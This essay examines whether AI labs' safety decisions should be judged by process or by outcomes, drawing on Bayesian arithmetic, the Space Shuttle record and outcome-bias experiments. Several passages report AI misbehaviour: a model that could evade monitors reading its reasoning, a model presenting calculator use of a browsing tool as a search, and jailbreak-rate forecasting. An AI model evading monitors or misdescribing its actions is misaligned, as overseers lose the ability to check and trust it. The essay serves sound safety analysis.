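# Judging AI lab safety decisions by process rather than by outcomes

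## The difference between a good decision and a good result

Companies that build advanced AI systems regularly decide whether to release or use one with a small chance of causing serious harm. Most of these decisions end without visible harm, and so would most careless ones. Judging them by process means examining how the company made its choice rather than what happened afterward. The approach comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. Poker players, statisticians and business schools all teach versions of it.

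Decision quality is how good a choice was given the information, options and stakes at the time, regardless of what followed. The outcome is what happened after the decision, including harm that nobody noticed. The process is how the deciders reached their choice: what evidence they gathered, which alternatives they weighed, whose objections they heard and which rules they followed. Good processes usually go with good decisions, but a hurried manager sometimes picks the same option that careful analysis would have picked. Outsiders have to infer decision quality, and the dispute is over whether the process or the outcome gives them better evidence.

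A decision can be judged ex ante, from the position of someone who does not yet know the result, or ex post, with the result known. In Amstat News' *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), the statistician Mark Otto illustrates the difference by charting a forecast, which at each step uses only the data so far, and a smoothed estimate, which also uses all the later data. When the series jumps to a new level, the forecast lags behind for a few steps, however good the model, while the smoothed line passes smoothly through the jump. Anyone who blames the forecaster for missing the jump is comparing the forecast with a line that could only be drawn later.

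Poker players call the mistake of judging a decision by its result "resulting", and psychologists call the tendency behind it outcome bias. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) uses poker to explain why this is misleading. The correct play is the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that probability is only 51%. A player who makes it every time will still lose 49 hands in 100 on average, and those losses don't show that the play was wrong.

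### Four combinations

A decision can be sound or unsound, and its result good or bad. The table below gives an everyday case of each combination, adapted from two examples in the Decision Education Foundation's *Decision Chain*. The names for the four cells are Otto's.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound decision** | A candidate applies for a job she really wants and gets it ("deserved win") | She applies and does not get it ("bad beat") |
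| **Unsound decision** | A driver goes a year without car insurance and has no accident ("dumb luck") | He has an accident and pays for the damage himself ("just deserts") |

Along each row the decision stays the same and only luck changes. Otto observes that people tend to judge by column, praising whatever ended well. He thinks dumb luck is the most harmful of the four, because people are rewarded for a bad decision before anyone notices the flaw in it. The uninsured driver has saved a year's premiums, which encourages going uninsured again next year.

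Real cases do not always fit neatly into one cell. Otto recalls a dry year when ponds and ducks were both scarce, yet the model used to set duck-hunting rules unexpectedly recommended another liberal season. The technical team followed the recommendation, largely to keep regulators and hunters committed to the system. It later learned that none of the regulatory teams had taken their full liberal seasons, which gave the ducks some protection. Otto still asks whether the team made a sound decision or got lucky, and he concludes that good outcomes deserve the same audit as bad ones.

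### What AI companies decide, and who decides

Releasing a new model is a lab's most visible safety decision, but not its only one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a policy for assessing severe risks, also covers important AI agents that only the company's staff will use. It applies to significant changes in how people can use an existing model as well, such as letting customers retrain it or publishing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

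Internal use belongs on the list because a model can do harm before the public sees it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, explains that employees may misuse the model, thieves may steal its weights, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended while it works inside the company. METR points out that the risk of theft makes even the decision to train a model hard to reverse, since a company can switch off access to the model and still hold weights worth stealing.

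Companies also decide whether to weaken a safeguard. OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Delays are decisions too, and OpenAI made several in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, it disclosed in *Pacing model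 development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. By 1 September, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It released the model two days later.

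A decision to hold back also needs a defence, because it has drawbacks. OpenAI reported that the new security standards had brought great expense and delay to its research. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, goes further in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), arguing that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument suits a company that wants to proceed, which is a reason to examine it closely but not to dismiss it. Results are an especially poor guide to whether a delay was right, since nobody sees the harm it prevented or the benefits lost to it.

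In most of these cases, the company's own executives decide. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and then the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. The executives appoint the group's members and can act without its participation, though the board can reverse their decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other developers already create, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

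Safety frameworks are one of three kinds of document that give outsiders a view of these decisions. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities call for which precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) says its framework includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, such frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. Companies can rewrite their own frameworks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun revising its framework just as its models approached the framework's highest thresholds.

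A system card is a document a company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, describes a period of restricted internal use before staff could use Astra more widely as a coding agent. A risk report is a company's periodic argument about how much risk its models pose and why it is proceeding. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, separately from its model releases.

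### A release with a 2% chance of grave harm

Suppose a company is ready to release a model, and releasing it now carries a 2% chance of grave harm. Another month of work on safeguards would cut that chance to 0.2%, and almost anyone who weighed the harm against the delay would wait. The company releases the model anyway. The decision is unsound, but it ends harmlessly 98 times in 100, so an observer who judges decisions by their results would praise it almost every time.

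A second company takes the month and releases with a 0.2% chance of causing harm. In about 978 of every 1,000 such pairs, neither release causes harm, and the observer gives both companies the same mark. In about 20 pairs, only the hasty company causes harm. In about 2, only the careful company does, and the observer wrongly ranks the hasty company higher.

A result gives some evidence about the quality of a decision, but a grave harm gives far more than a harmless ending. Suppose an observer does not know which of the two companies made a release and considers either equally likely. A harmless ending lowers the probability that it was the hasty company from 50% to 49.5%. A grave harm raises it from 50% to 91%, because such harm is ten times as likely after the hasty release. Some business writers, quoted by the National Academies, call outcomes "irrelevant as a measure of decision quality".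 This is nearly right for harmless endings, which make up almost all of the record, but it goes too far for disasters.

A 2% risk of grave harm does not by itself make a release unsound. If holding the model back carried a 5% chance of equally grave harm, perhaps because defenders needed it to repair software before attackers struck, then releasing it would be the better choice. This release would end harmlessly 98 times in 100, as would a hasty one with the same risk. To tell them apart, an observer has to know what options the company had and what it had reason to believe about them.

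### The argument for judging by process

The case for judging lab safety decisions by process rests on five premises:

1. The quality of a decision depends on what the deciders could have known at the time.
2. For rare harms, results are mostly luck.
3. People who know the result judge the decision by it.
4. Companies can make their process visible to outsiders.
5. Judging the process does more good than harm.

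If all five premises hold, outsiders should judge these decisions mainly by how companies reach them. Each premise can be challenged, and the following sections test them. The phrase "could have known" in premise 1 is open to dispute, because a company that skipped a cheap test didn't know what it would have shown but had no good excuse for not knowing. Premise 2 is strongest for a single release and weakens as releases accumulate or when smaller failures warn of larger ones. Premise 3 is a psychological claim that experiments can test. Even if it is true, someone might argue that results should count when people assign blame or compensation.

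Premise 4 may fail because companies withhold information to protect trade secrets and security. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, commits the company to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. That record helps outsiders only if someone independent can read it. If premise 4 fails, results could be poor evidence and still be the best that outsiders have. Premise 5 is in doubt because companies held accountable for their process may put their effort into paperwork.

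### Form and substance

A reviewer can judge a process by whether the company took the steps it promised or by whether its reasoning was sound. Anthropic provides for both kinds of review. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Separately, outside experts assess the reasoning in some of its risk reports and say where they disagree.

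Two lapses that Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy page, in an entry from October 2024, show how far the two standards can diverge. The company completed a round of model evaluations three days later than its policy allowed. That was a failure of form, but Anthropic says the extra days made the evaluations better. Some evaluations also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it make many attempts and counting the best. A reviewer with a checklist might have passed those evaluations because they took place, even though they could have understated what the model could do. Anthropic judged that both lapses posed minimal risk, which is a judgment of substance that the company made about its own work.

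Checking whether a company followed its procedure is easier than judging the substance of its decision and leaves less to argue about, but it cannot settle whether a release was wise. Under OpenAI's framework, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, so a company can follow every step and still judge badly. McCombs School of Business' *Strategic Decision Making* offers a usable list for assessing substance: the right framing of the problem, feasible alternatives, reliable information, clear values and trade-offs, sound reasoning, and commitment to act.

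Someone reviewing the form of OpenAI's decision to release Astra would confirm that the company ran its evaluations, that the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and that an authorised executive made the decision. Someone reviewing the substance would start with the system card, which reports that in OpenAI's own tests Astra could sometimes, when instructed to, evade monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI was relying on such monitors as a second layer of protection. It answered that its main protection was the model's own good behaviour, and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Whether that answer was good enough depends on how well Astra's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour elsewhere, which a reviewer cannot learn by confirming that the release was authorised.

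## What a run of harmless releases shows about risk

One harmless release is almost no evidence that a lab was careful. But labs release many models, and a long record without a disaster might be enough to show that the lab was careful. This possibility tests premise 2, the claim that results are mostly luck when the harm in question is rare.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. Its odds form is convenient for comparing two hypotheses:

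odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for two hypotheses is the probability of the evidence if the first is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind about which hypothesis is true.

### Twenty releases without a disaster

Suppose a careful lab runs a 0.1% chance of disaster each time it releases a model, a reckless lab runs a 5% chance, and the releases are independent. The careful lab has a 98% chance (0.999²⁰) of getting through 20 releases without a disaster, and the reckless lab has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰). Twenty harmless releases therefore give a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of "careful", so an observer who began with even odds should now be 73% confident that the lab is careful.

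That is weak evidence from 20 releases, and a 5% risk is an extreme case. If the reckless lab's risk is 1% per release, still ten times the careful lab's, it has an 82% chance of completing all 20 without harm. The ratio drops to 1.2 to 1, and the observer's confidence that the lab is careful rises only from 50% to about 55%.

A disaster is far stronger evidence about risk than a harmless release, because a disaster is 50 times as likely if the risk was 5% as if it was 0.1%.

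| What the observer sees | If the reckless lab's risk is 5% | If the reckless lab's risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 harmless release | 1.05 to 1 for "careful" | 1.01 to 1 for "careful" |
| 20 harmless releases | 2.7 to 1 for "careful" | 1.2 to 1 for "careful" |
| 100 harmless releases | 153 to 1 for "careful" | 2.5 to 1 for "careful" |
| 1 disaster | 50 to 1 for "reckless" | 10 to 1 for "reckless" |

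Both labs' releases usually end harmlessly, so each harmless release is only weak evidence that a lab is careful. It would take about 78 of them to cancel out the evidence from one disaster if the reckless lab's risk is 5%, and about 254 if it is 1%. A disaster is strong evidence of recklessness, but disasters are rare even at reckless labs. A lab with a 1% risk has about a four in five chance of making 20 releases without one.

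Premise 2 is therefore strong when applied to a moderately reckless lab, but weak when applied to a wildly reckless one with a long record. A hundred harmless releases, for example, would almost rule out a 5% risk of harm per release.

Under the rule, the result also depends heavily on the odds before the evidence. If an observer has watched a lab skip tests and thinks it four times as likely to be reckless as careful, the odds still favor "reckless" by about 1.5 to 1 after 20 harmless releases, even assuming a 5% risk. In a young industry with few releases, those starting odds have to come mostly from what people know about how a lab works.

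### The rule of three

Real labs do not come in two types with known risks. A more general question is how large a risk a clean record can rule out. If the risk per trial is p, the chance of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual statistical convention is to find the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The upper 95% limit on the risk after n trials without an event is therefore roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

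Surgeons in Cologne recommended the rule to their colleagues, many of whom were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credit the formula to Hanley and advise using it when n is above 30. For 20 releases it gives 15%, and the exact calculation gives 14%. By this standard, a lab with 20 harmless releases has ruled out only disaster risks above about one in seven per release.

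To support a claim that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, a lab would need about 3,000 harmless releases. At one a month, that would take 250 years. Pooling every lab's releases would reach that number sooner, but it would give an average for the industry, which could be low even if a few labs were reckless.

Counting uses instead of releases does not make the record stronger evidence of safety, even though people send AI models billions of messages without disaster. If disasters happen at random at a constant rate, a year without one rules out only rates above about three a year, however many messages people sent in that year.

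The 3/n limit is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. A lab's 20 clean releases are too few to rule out a 15% risk, but they don't show that its risk is that high. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits out of caution can backfire when people base later decisions on them. It advises that it is better "to be candid than conservative" by putting everything known about the risk into the starting estimate and reporting the full uncertainty that remains. For a lab, the relevant knowledge includes its test results, its safeguards and the quality of its reasoning.

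### Why releases are not repeated trials

The calculations so far assume that every release carries the same risk. In practice each release involves a different, usually more capable model, so the risk may be rising even as harmless releases accumulate. When OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the company's Critical threshold for hacking, the harmless releases of weaker models were poor evidence about what Astra might do.

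*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how much a self-driving car's safety record still counts when driving conditions change. In one example, a car has driven safely through the winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. Even if an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide only as much evidence as about 120 summer ones, and more winter driving brings diminishing returns. The car has not changed, and there are good reasons to expect easier conditions. A lab releasing a more capable model has neither advantage, so its record with earlier models should presumably count for less.

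The outcomes of a lab's releases are also correlated, because its models share training methods, safeguards and staff, and face the same attackers. If no skilled group happened to try to misuse AI during a two-year period, 20 releases in that period were all harmless for the same reason, and they are closer to one trial than to 20 independent ones.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how much correlation between test results can weaken the evidence from a run of passes. Their example is the safety system of a nuclear power station, which must fail no more than once per 10,000 demands. In the extreme case, where every test repeats the result of the first, a system that misses this target can still have a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there are ten tests or ten million.

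Salako and Zhao then imagine assessors who give a 5% probability to this kind of correlation, and calculate the lowest confidence in the system that those assessors' beliefs allow. This confidence rises at first as clean tests accumulate, then falls towards zero. Even a fairly safe system would eventually fail if the tests were any good, so an endless clean run makes it more likely that the tests are too easy or that the checker is missing failures. Twenty releases are far too few for this to happen to a lab's record, but it is still worth asking why nothing has gone wrong.

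Some releases may have caused harm that nobody noticed. If outsiders detect only half of all disasters, the 2.7 to 1 ratio for 20 clean releases falls to 1.6 to 1. Detection may also differ between labs. A reckless lab with a 1% risk that notices one harm in ten will have the same visible record as a careful lab with a 0.1% risk that notices every harm. Delay can also hide harm, since a thief may use stolen weights long after observers have counted the release as harmless.

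### Lessons from flight software and the Space Shuttle

Aviation engineers faced the problem of proving very low risks decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. That implies about 10 billion hours between failures. Seeing one failure would take more than a million years with a single test copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

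Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another approach is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But the versions may not fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing can't establish independence at the level required either,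 because joint failures could be a thousand times as frequent as calculated and a century of testing would still probably not reveal one.

AI labs also stack safeguards, as OpenAI did by relying on both Astra's own good behaviour and the monitors behind it. Multiplying the two failure rates would give a reassuringly small risk, but that figure would be right only if the circumstances in which the model misbehaves are unrelated to those in which it evades the monitors. Nobody holds AI releases to a one-in-a-billion standard, and showing that a risk is below 1 in 1,000 would take far less testing than flight software needs. But a lab cannot repeat the same release thousands of times.

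NASA's managers had a similarly short record when they judged the Space Shuttle's risk. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Shuttle Challenger and its crew. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, he pointed out, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

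The Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last flight. If the risk of a loss was 1 in 100 per flight, as engineers estimated, a run like that had a 79% chance of happening. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, the run was almost certain. The 24 safe flights were therefore only 1.3 times as likely on the managers' estimate as on the engineers'. Challenger's loss was 1,000 times as likely on the engineers' estimate as on the managers'.

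Feynman found that before the Challenger accident, NASA officials often accepted a known risk because earlier shuttle flights had survived it. He compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. Some of those flights had returned with damaged seals, a warning that a count of disasters leaves out.

Other rockets provided better evidence. Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. AI labs have no comparable record of past disasters for estimating a base rate.

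Even the engineers seem to have been too optimistic. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, NASA analysts used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk of the early missions. According to the space history site collectSPACE, they put the risk at about 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with the loss of Challenger. At those odds, the Shuttle had only about a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely. The analysts knew what had later gone wrong, unlike the people who approved those flights.

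### Harms common enough to count

Results are informative when failures are frequent, quick to appear and easy to measure. The Shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, mostly on the ground. Thirteen of those failures came in the first half of that time and three in the second. Feynman could see from this that the engines were improving, but he still guessed that new problems alone posed a risk of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

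Many failures of AI models happen often enough to measure by counting them. They include wrong answers and successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose one model gives wrong answers 1% of the time and another 5%. Over 1,000 questions, the first will make about 10 errors and the second about 50, a difference that chance will hardly ever erase. A test of only 20 questions would be much less informative, since the second model would have a 36% chance of making no errors.

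A developer can estimate how often a model will misbehave before releasing it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying users' past conversations and having a new model write the next reply. Across several models, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates OpenAI measured after release. The method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service handling a billion messages a day, behaviour just below that limit would still occur about 5,000 times.

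The worst forecasting error in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) was about how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would use a web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They could discover the error because the behaviour was common enough to count. If a lab underestimated the risk of a disaster by the same factor, putting it at 1 in 20,000 per release when it was really about 1 in 1,000, its record would almost certainly look the same for years at either level of risk.

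### When a common harm can stand in for a rare one

Rare disasters leave little evidence, but tracking something more frequent in their place can mislead if the two don't rise and fall together. An independent panel, quoted by CBS News, found that before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, the oil company BP had greatly reduced injuries to individual workers and had wrongly taken this as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of major accidents. A summary by the US Department of Energy (2007) described the result as "a false sense of confidence". Falls and cuts have different causes from explosions, so a company can prevent falls and cuts without doing much to prevent explosions.

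A common harm is a useful proxy for a rare one to the extent that they share causes. Jailbreaks share some causes with disasters. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon usually has to get past a model's refusals, so a falling jailbreak rate makes one route to disaster harder. But it is not evidence about whether thieves can steal the model's weights, or whether the model will pursue goals of its own inside the company. The rate of wrong answers is a worse proxy, because a model that makes fewer mistakes may be more helpful to an attacker.

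In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to quantify the link between common and rare failures. A prompt that a model refuses today may succeed on the thousandth try, so they estimate each prompt's probability of success in a small test. They rescale these probabilities, fit a straight line to the ten highest and extend it to predict how likely the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set is to succeed. They tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time.

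The line is reliable only if the test contains the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt type that occurs once in a hundred million messages. A million test prompts would probably include none, but ten billion messages from users would include about a hundred. When Schwarzer and Niekum applied the forecast to real prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated the highest risk of an offensive reply for all eleven models they tried. They argue that if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common ones can succeed. They propose retraining the model so that its failures follow a more predictable pattern, which cut the squared forecasting error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings.

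Another approach is to make rare failures happen more often in testing and then correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model so that it produces harmful replies more readily, then uses the results to estimate the probability for the original model. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. If a tenth of prompts produce a fairly bad reply, a tenth of those produce a worse one, and a tenth of those produce the worst kind, then the worst kind has a probability of 1 in 1,000. A tester can estimate each of the three steps from a modest sample. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models would produce extremely long replies.

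Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts artificially and caution that their figures do not show how often a behaviour will occur in real use. Testers must also specify in advance how to score the severity of a reply. They can do that for excessive length or for instructions on making a known poison, but not for a kind of harm nobody has thought of.

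## Outcome bias and hindsight bias in experiments and in the field

A single harmless release should barely change anyone's opinion of a lab. Premise 3 is that people react much more strongly, because knowing how a decision turned out changes how good they think it was. Psychologists have tested this with written scenarios since the 1970s, and economists have looked for the same effect in professional sport. They have found it in students, doctors and coaches, though its size varies a lot and some of it may be reasonable.

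### A heart operation that succeeds or fails

The standard experiment is in Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), which gave 20 students 15 short medical cases. In one, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version of this case the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

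The students rated the decision itself, including the thinking behind it, on a scale from 3 to −3. A 3 meant the decision was clearly correct and the opposite choice would be inexcusable, a 0 meant the two choices were equally good, and a −3 meant the decision was incorrect and inexcusable. The physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Seven pairs of cases differed only in their result. Students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time, the failed version higher 9% of the time, and the two the same otherwise. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results ought to count. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway.

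Twenty students is a small sample, and each saw both versions of a case, so they could remember an earlier answer and repeat it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom read only one version. The researchers registered their predictions and analyses before collecting the data.

| Who decided to operate | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Effect size (d) |
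|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The effect size d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around their average. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a d of 1.10 would give a random person who read about a success about a 78% chance of rating the physician's decision higher than a random person who read about a failure. With no bias, the chance would be 50%.

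Participants who read about a failed operation still rated the choice to operate above zero on average, which means they leaned towards thinking it correct. But they thought it much less clearly correct than participants who read about a success did.

Among participants who said that results should not count, d was still 0.64. That estimate comes from only 44 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08, so the bias in this group could be slight or very large. More notably, few participants held this view. On a scale where 5 meant that results should definitely count, average answers in the four groups ranged from 4.1 to 4.5. Unlike the students in 1988, most participants believed that results should count and judged accordingly. Even that belief depended partly on the result, since it was slightly stronger among those who had read about a success.

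### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once a result is known, to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975, in experiments that Baron and Hershey describe. Fischhoff gave people a scenario, told them how it had ended, and asked what probability someone who did not know the ending would have given it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities uninformed people actually gave. Knowing the ending also changed which details of the scenario they considered relevant.

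Hindsight bias distorts the estimate of the risk, while outcome bias distorts the judgment of the decision even when people agree on the risk. Suppose a lab releases a model with a 2% chance of grave harm, and the harm occurs. An observer who now insists that the risk was obviously 20% is showing hindsight bias. An observer who accepts that the risk was 2% and would have approved the release the day before, but now calls it a bad decision, is showing outcome bias. In real disputes the two usually occur together and are hard to separate. After a harmless release, both make the lab look better, since the risk seems smaller in retrospect and the decision seems wiser.

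Outcome bias and hindsight bias can both affect legal judgments. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2011) describes an experiment by LaBine and LaBine in which participants acted as jurors in a malpractice suit against the therapist of a potentially violent patient. Knowing the result changed their views of what the therapist should have known (hindsight bias) and should have done (outcome bias).

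Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, compared judgments made in foresight and in hindsight. One group considered, as if at a public hearing, whether a city should take further precautions against a flood. Another group read parallel evidence as if at a trial, after a flood had damaged someone's property, and decided whether the city had been negligent. Most people in the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precautions. The second group put the probability of a flood higher, and most of them found the city negligent for reaching the same conclusion as most of the first group.

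### Whether raters are making a sensible inference

Someone who hears that a patient died may reasonably suspect that the physician ignored a warning sign. The outcome can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew, and treating it as one is not a bias. Baron and Hershey accept that it is reasonable to start by suspecting bad decisions if all anyone knows is that a space shuttle has crashed. It is also reasonable to suspect them at first if all anyone knows is that a lab's release caused grave harm.

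A fair test of outcome bias therefore has to give the rater everything the decider knew. Stating the 8% death rate mostly achieves this, because a death then reveals nothing new about the odds. But some raters might still imagine that the physician knew more than the description included, or performed the operation badly. In a pilot study, participants mentioned surgical skill as a reason for taking results into account. This could explain why the effect in the replication was larger for physicians, but it does not explain the effect for patients, who had no medical expertise and did not perform the operation.

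In a later experiment, Baron and Hershey told 29 students that the physician did not perform the operation, had no control over who did, and had no relevant information beyond what the students were reading. They also left out the ratings of anyone who thought that results should count. The bias remained but was small, about 3 points on a scale from −30 to 30. Each student again saw both versions of every case, which probably reduced the bias.

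Gambles leave even less room for hidden information. In another experiment, participants judged a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On the same 60-point scale, they rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also took into account what the rejected option would have paid. Taking the safe $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won. People could likewise judge a lab more harshly for delaying a model if a rival released a similar one without visible harm.

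In the most telling experiment, the lucky person was the worse decision-maker. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students in a course on thinking and decision-making to imagine another student choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win them $20 each. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. In half the scenarios, the other student drew first from the mystery deck, returned the card, and then switched to the ordinary deck. Switching is correct after a black card but a mistake after a red one, because a red card is evidence that the mystery deck has more red cards than black.

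In these scenarios, the student who lost both draws had therefore chosen better than the one who won both, but participants favoured the winner. Of the 29 who read about a winner, 13 became more willing to let that student decide for them and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read about a loser, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

The heart-operation studies can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them, because neither included a group that heard no result. The difference matters for AI companies because nearly all of their releases end without visible harm. If only failures affected people's judgment, companies would get no undeserved credit for harmless releases. In the card experiment, participants stated their willingness before they heard about any draws, and it tended to rise after wins as well as fall after losses. But across all the scenarios,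 67 of the 111 students did not change their answers.

Baron and Hershey concede that raters may not believe what they are told about the decider's information. This explanation is less plausible for bets on a roulette wheel than for a physician's decisions. Nobody gives people judging an AI company reliable odds, so part of their reaction to a disaster would be sound inference. A noticeable rise in trust after just one harmless release would be much harder to defend as inference.

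### Expert reviewers

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested specialists, who might be harder to mislead than students and online volunteers. They took 21 cases in which a patient had been injured and wrote a second version of each, identical except that a temporary injury became a plausible permanent one or the reverse. The 112 practising anaesthetists who reviewed the cases tended to judge the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent.

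APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* explains that the experiment came out of a long-running American project on anaesthesia claims. The project relied on independent reviewers to identify substandard care, so its investigators wanted to know how biased those reviewers might be. An outside expert who assesses an AI company after an incident has much the same job as the reviewers.

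Hidden information is a stronger concern here than in the gambling experiments. A permanent injury might suggest that the care was worse than the notes recorded, and an experienced anaesthetist could be right to suspect it. But reviewers of real incidents also work from incomplete notes, and they can't tell how much of their suspicion comes from expertise and how much from bias.

### Footballers whose shots hit the post

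Participants who rate a stranger in a vignette, a short written scenario, have nothing at stake. Studies of professional sport show whether the bias persists when careers and money depend on the judgment. These studies need situations in which the result was luck. *Fooled by Performance Randomness* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) uses football shots that hit the goalpost or crossbar, where a few centimetres can determine whether the ball bounces in or out.

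Gauriot and Page report in The Conversation that 2,387 such shots went in and 10,679 did not. They matched each scoring shot with non-scoring shots taken from within 45 centimetres of the same spot, and found no visible difference in the players' skill or performance. Yet journalists gave the scorers much higher match ratings, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next match. Neither better play after the goal nor better expected performance in the next match explained this.

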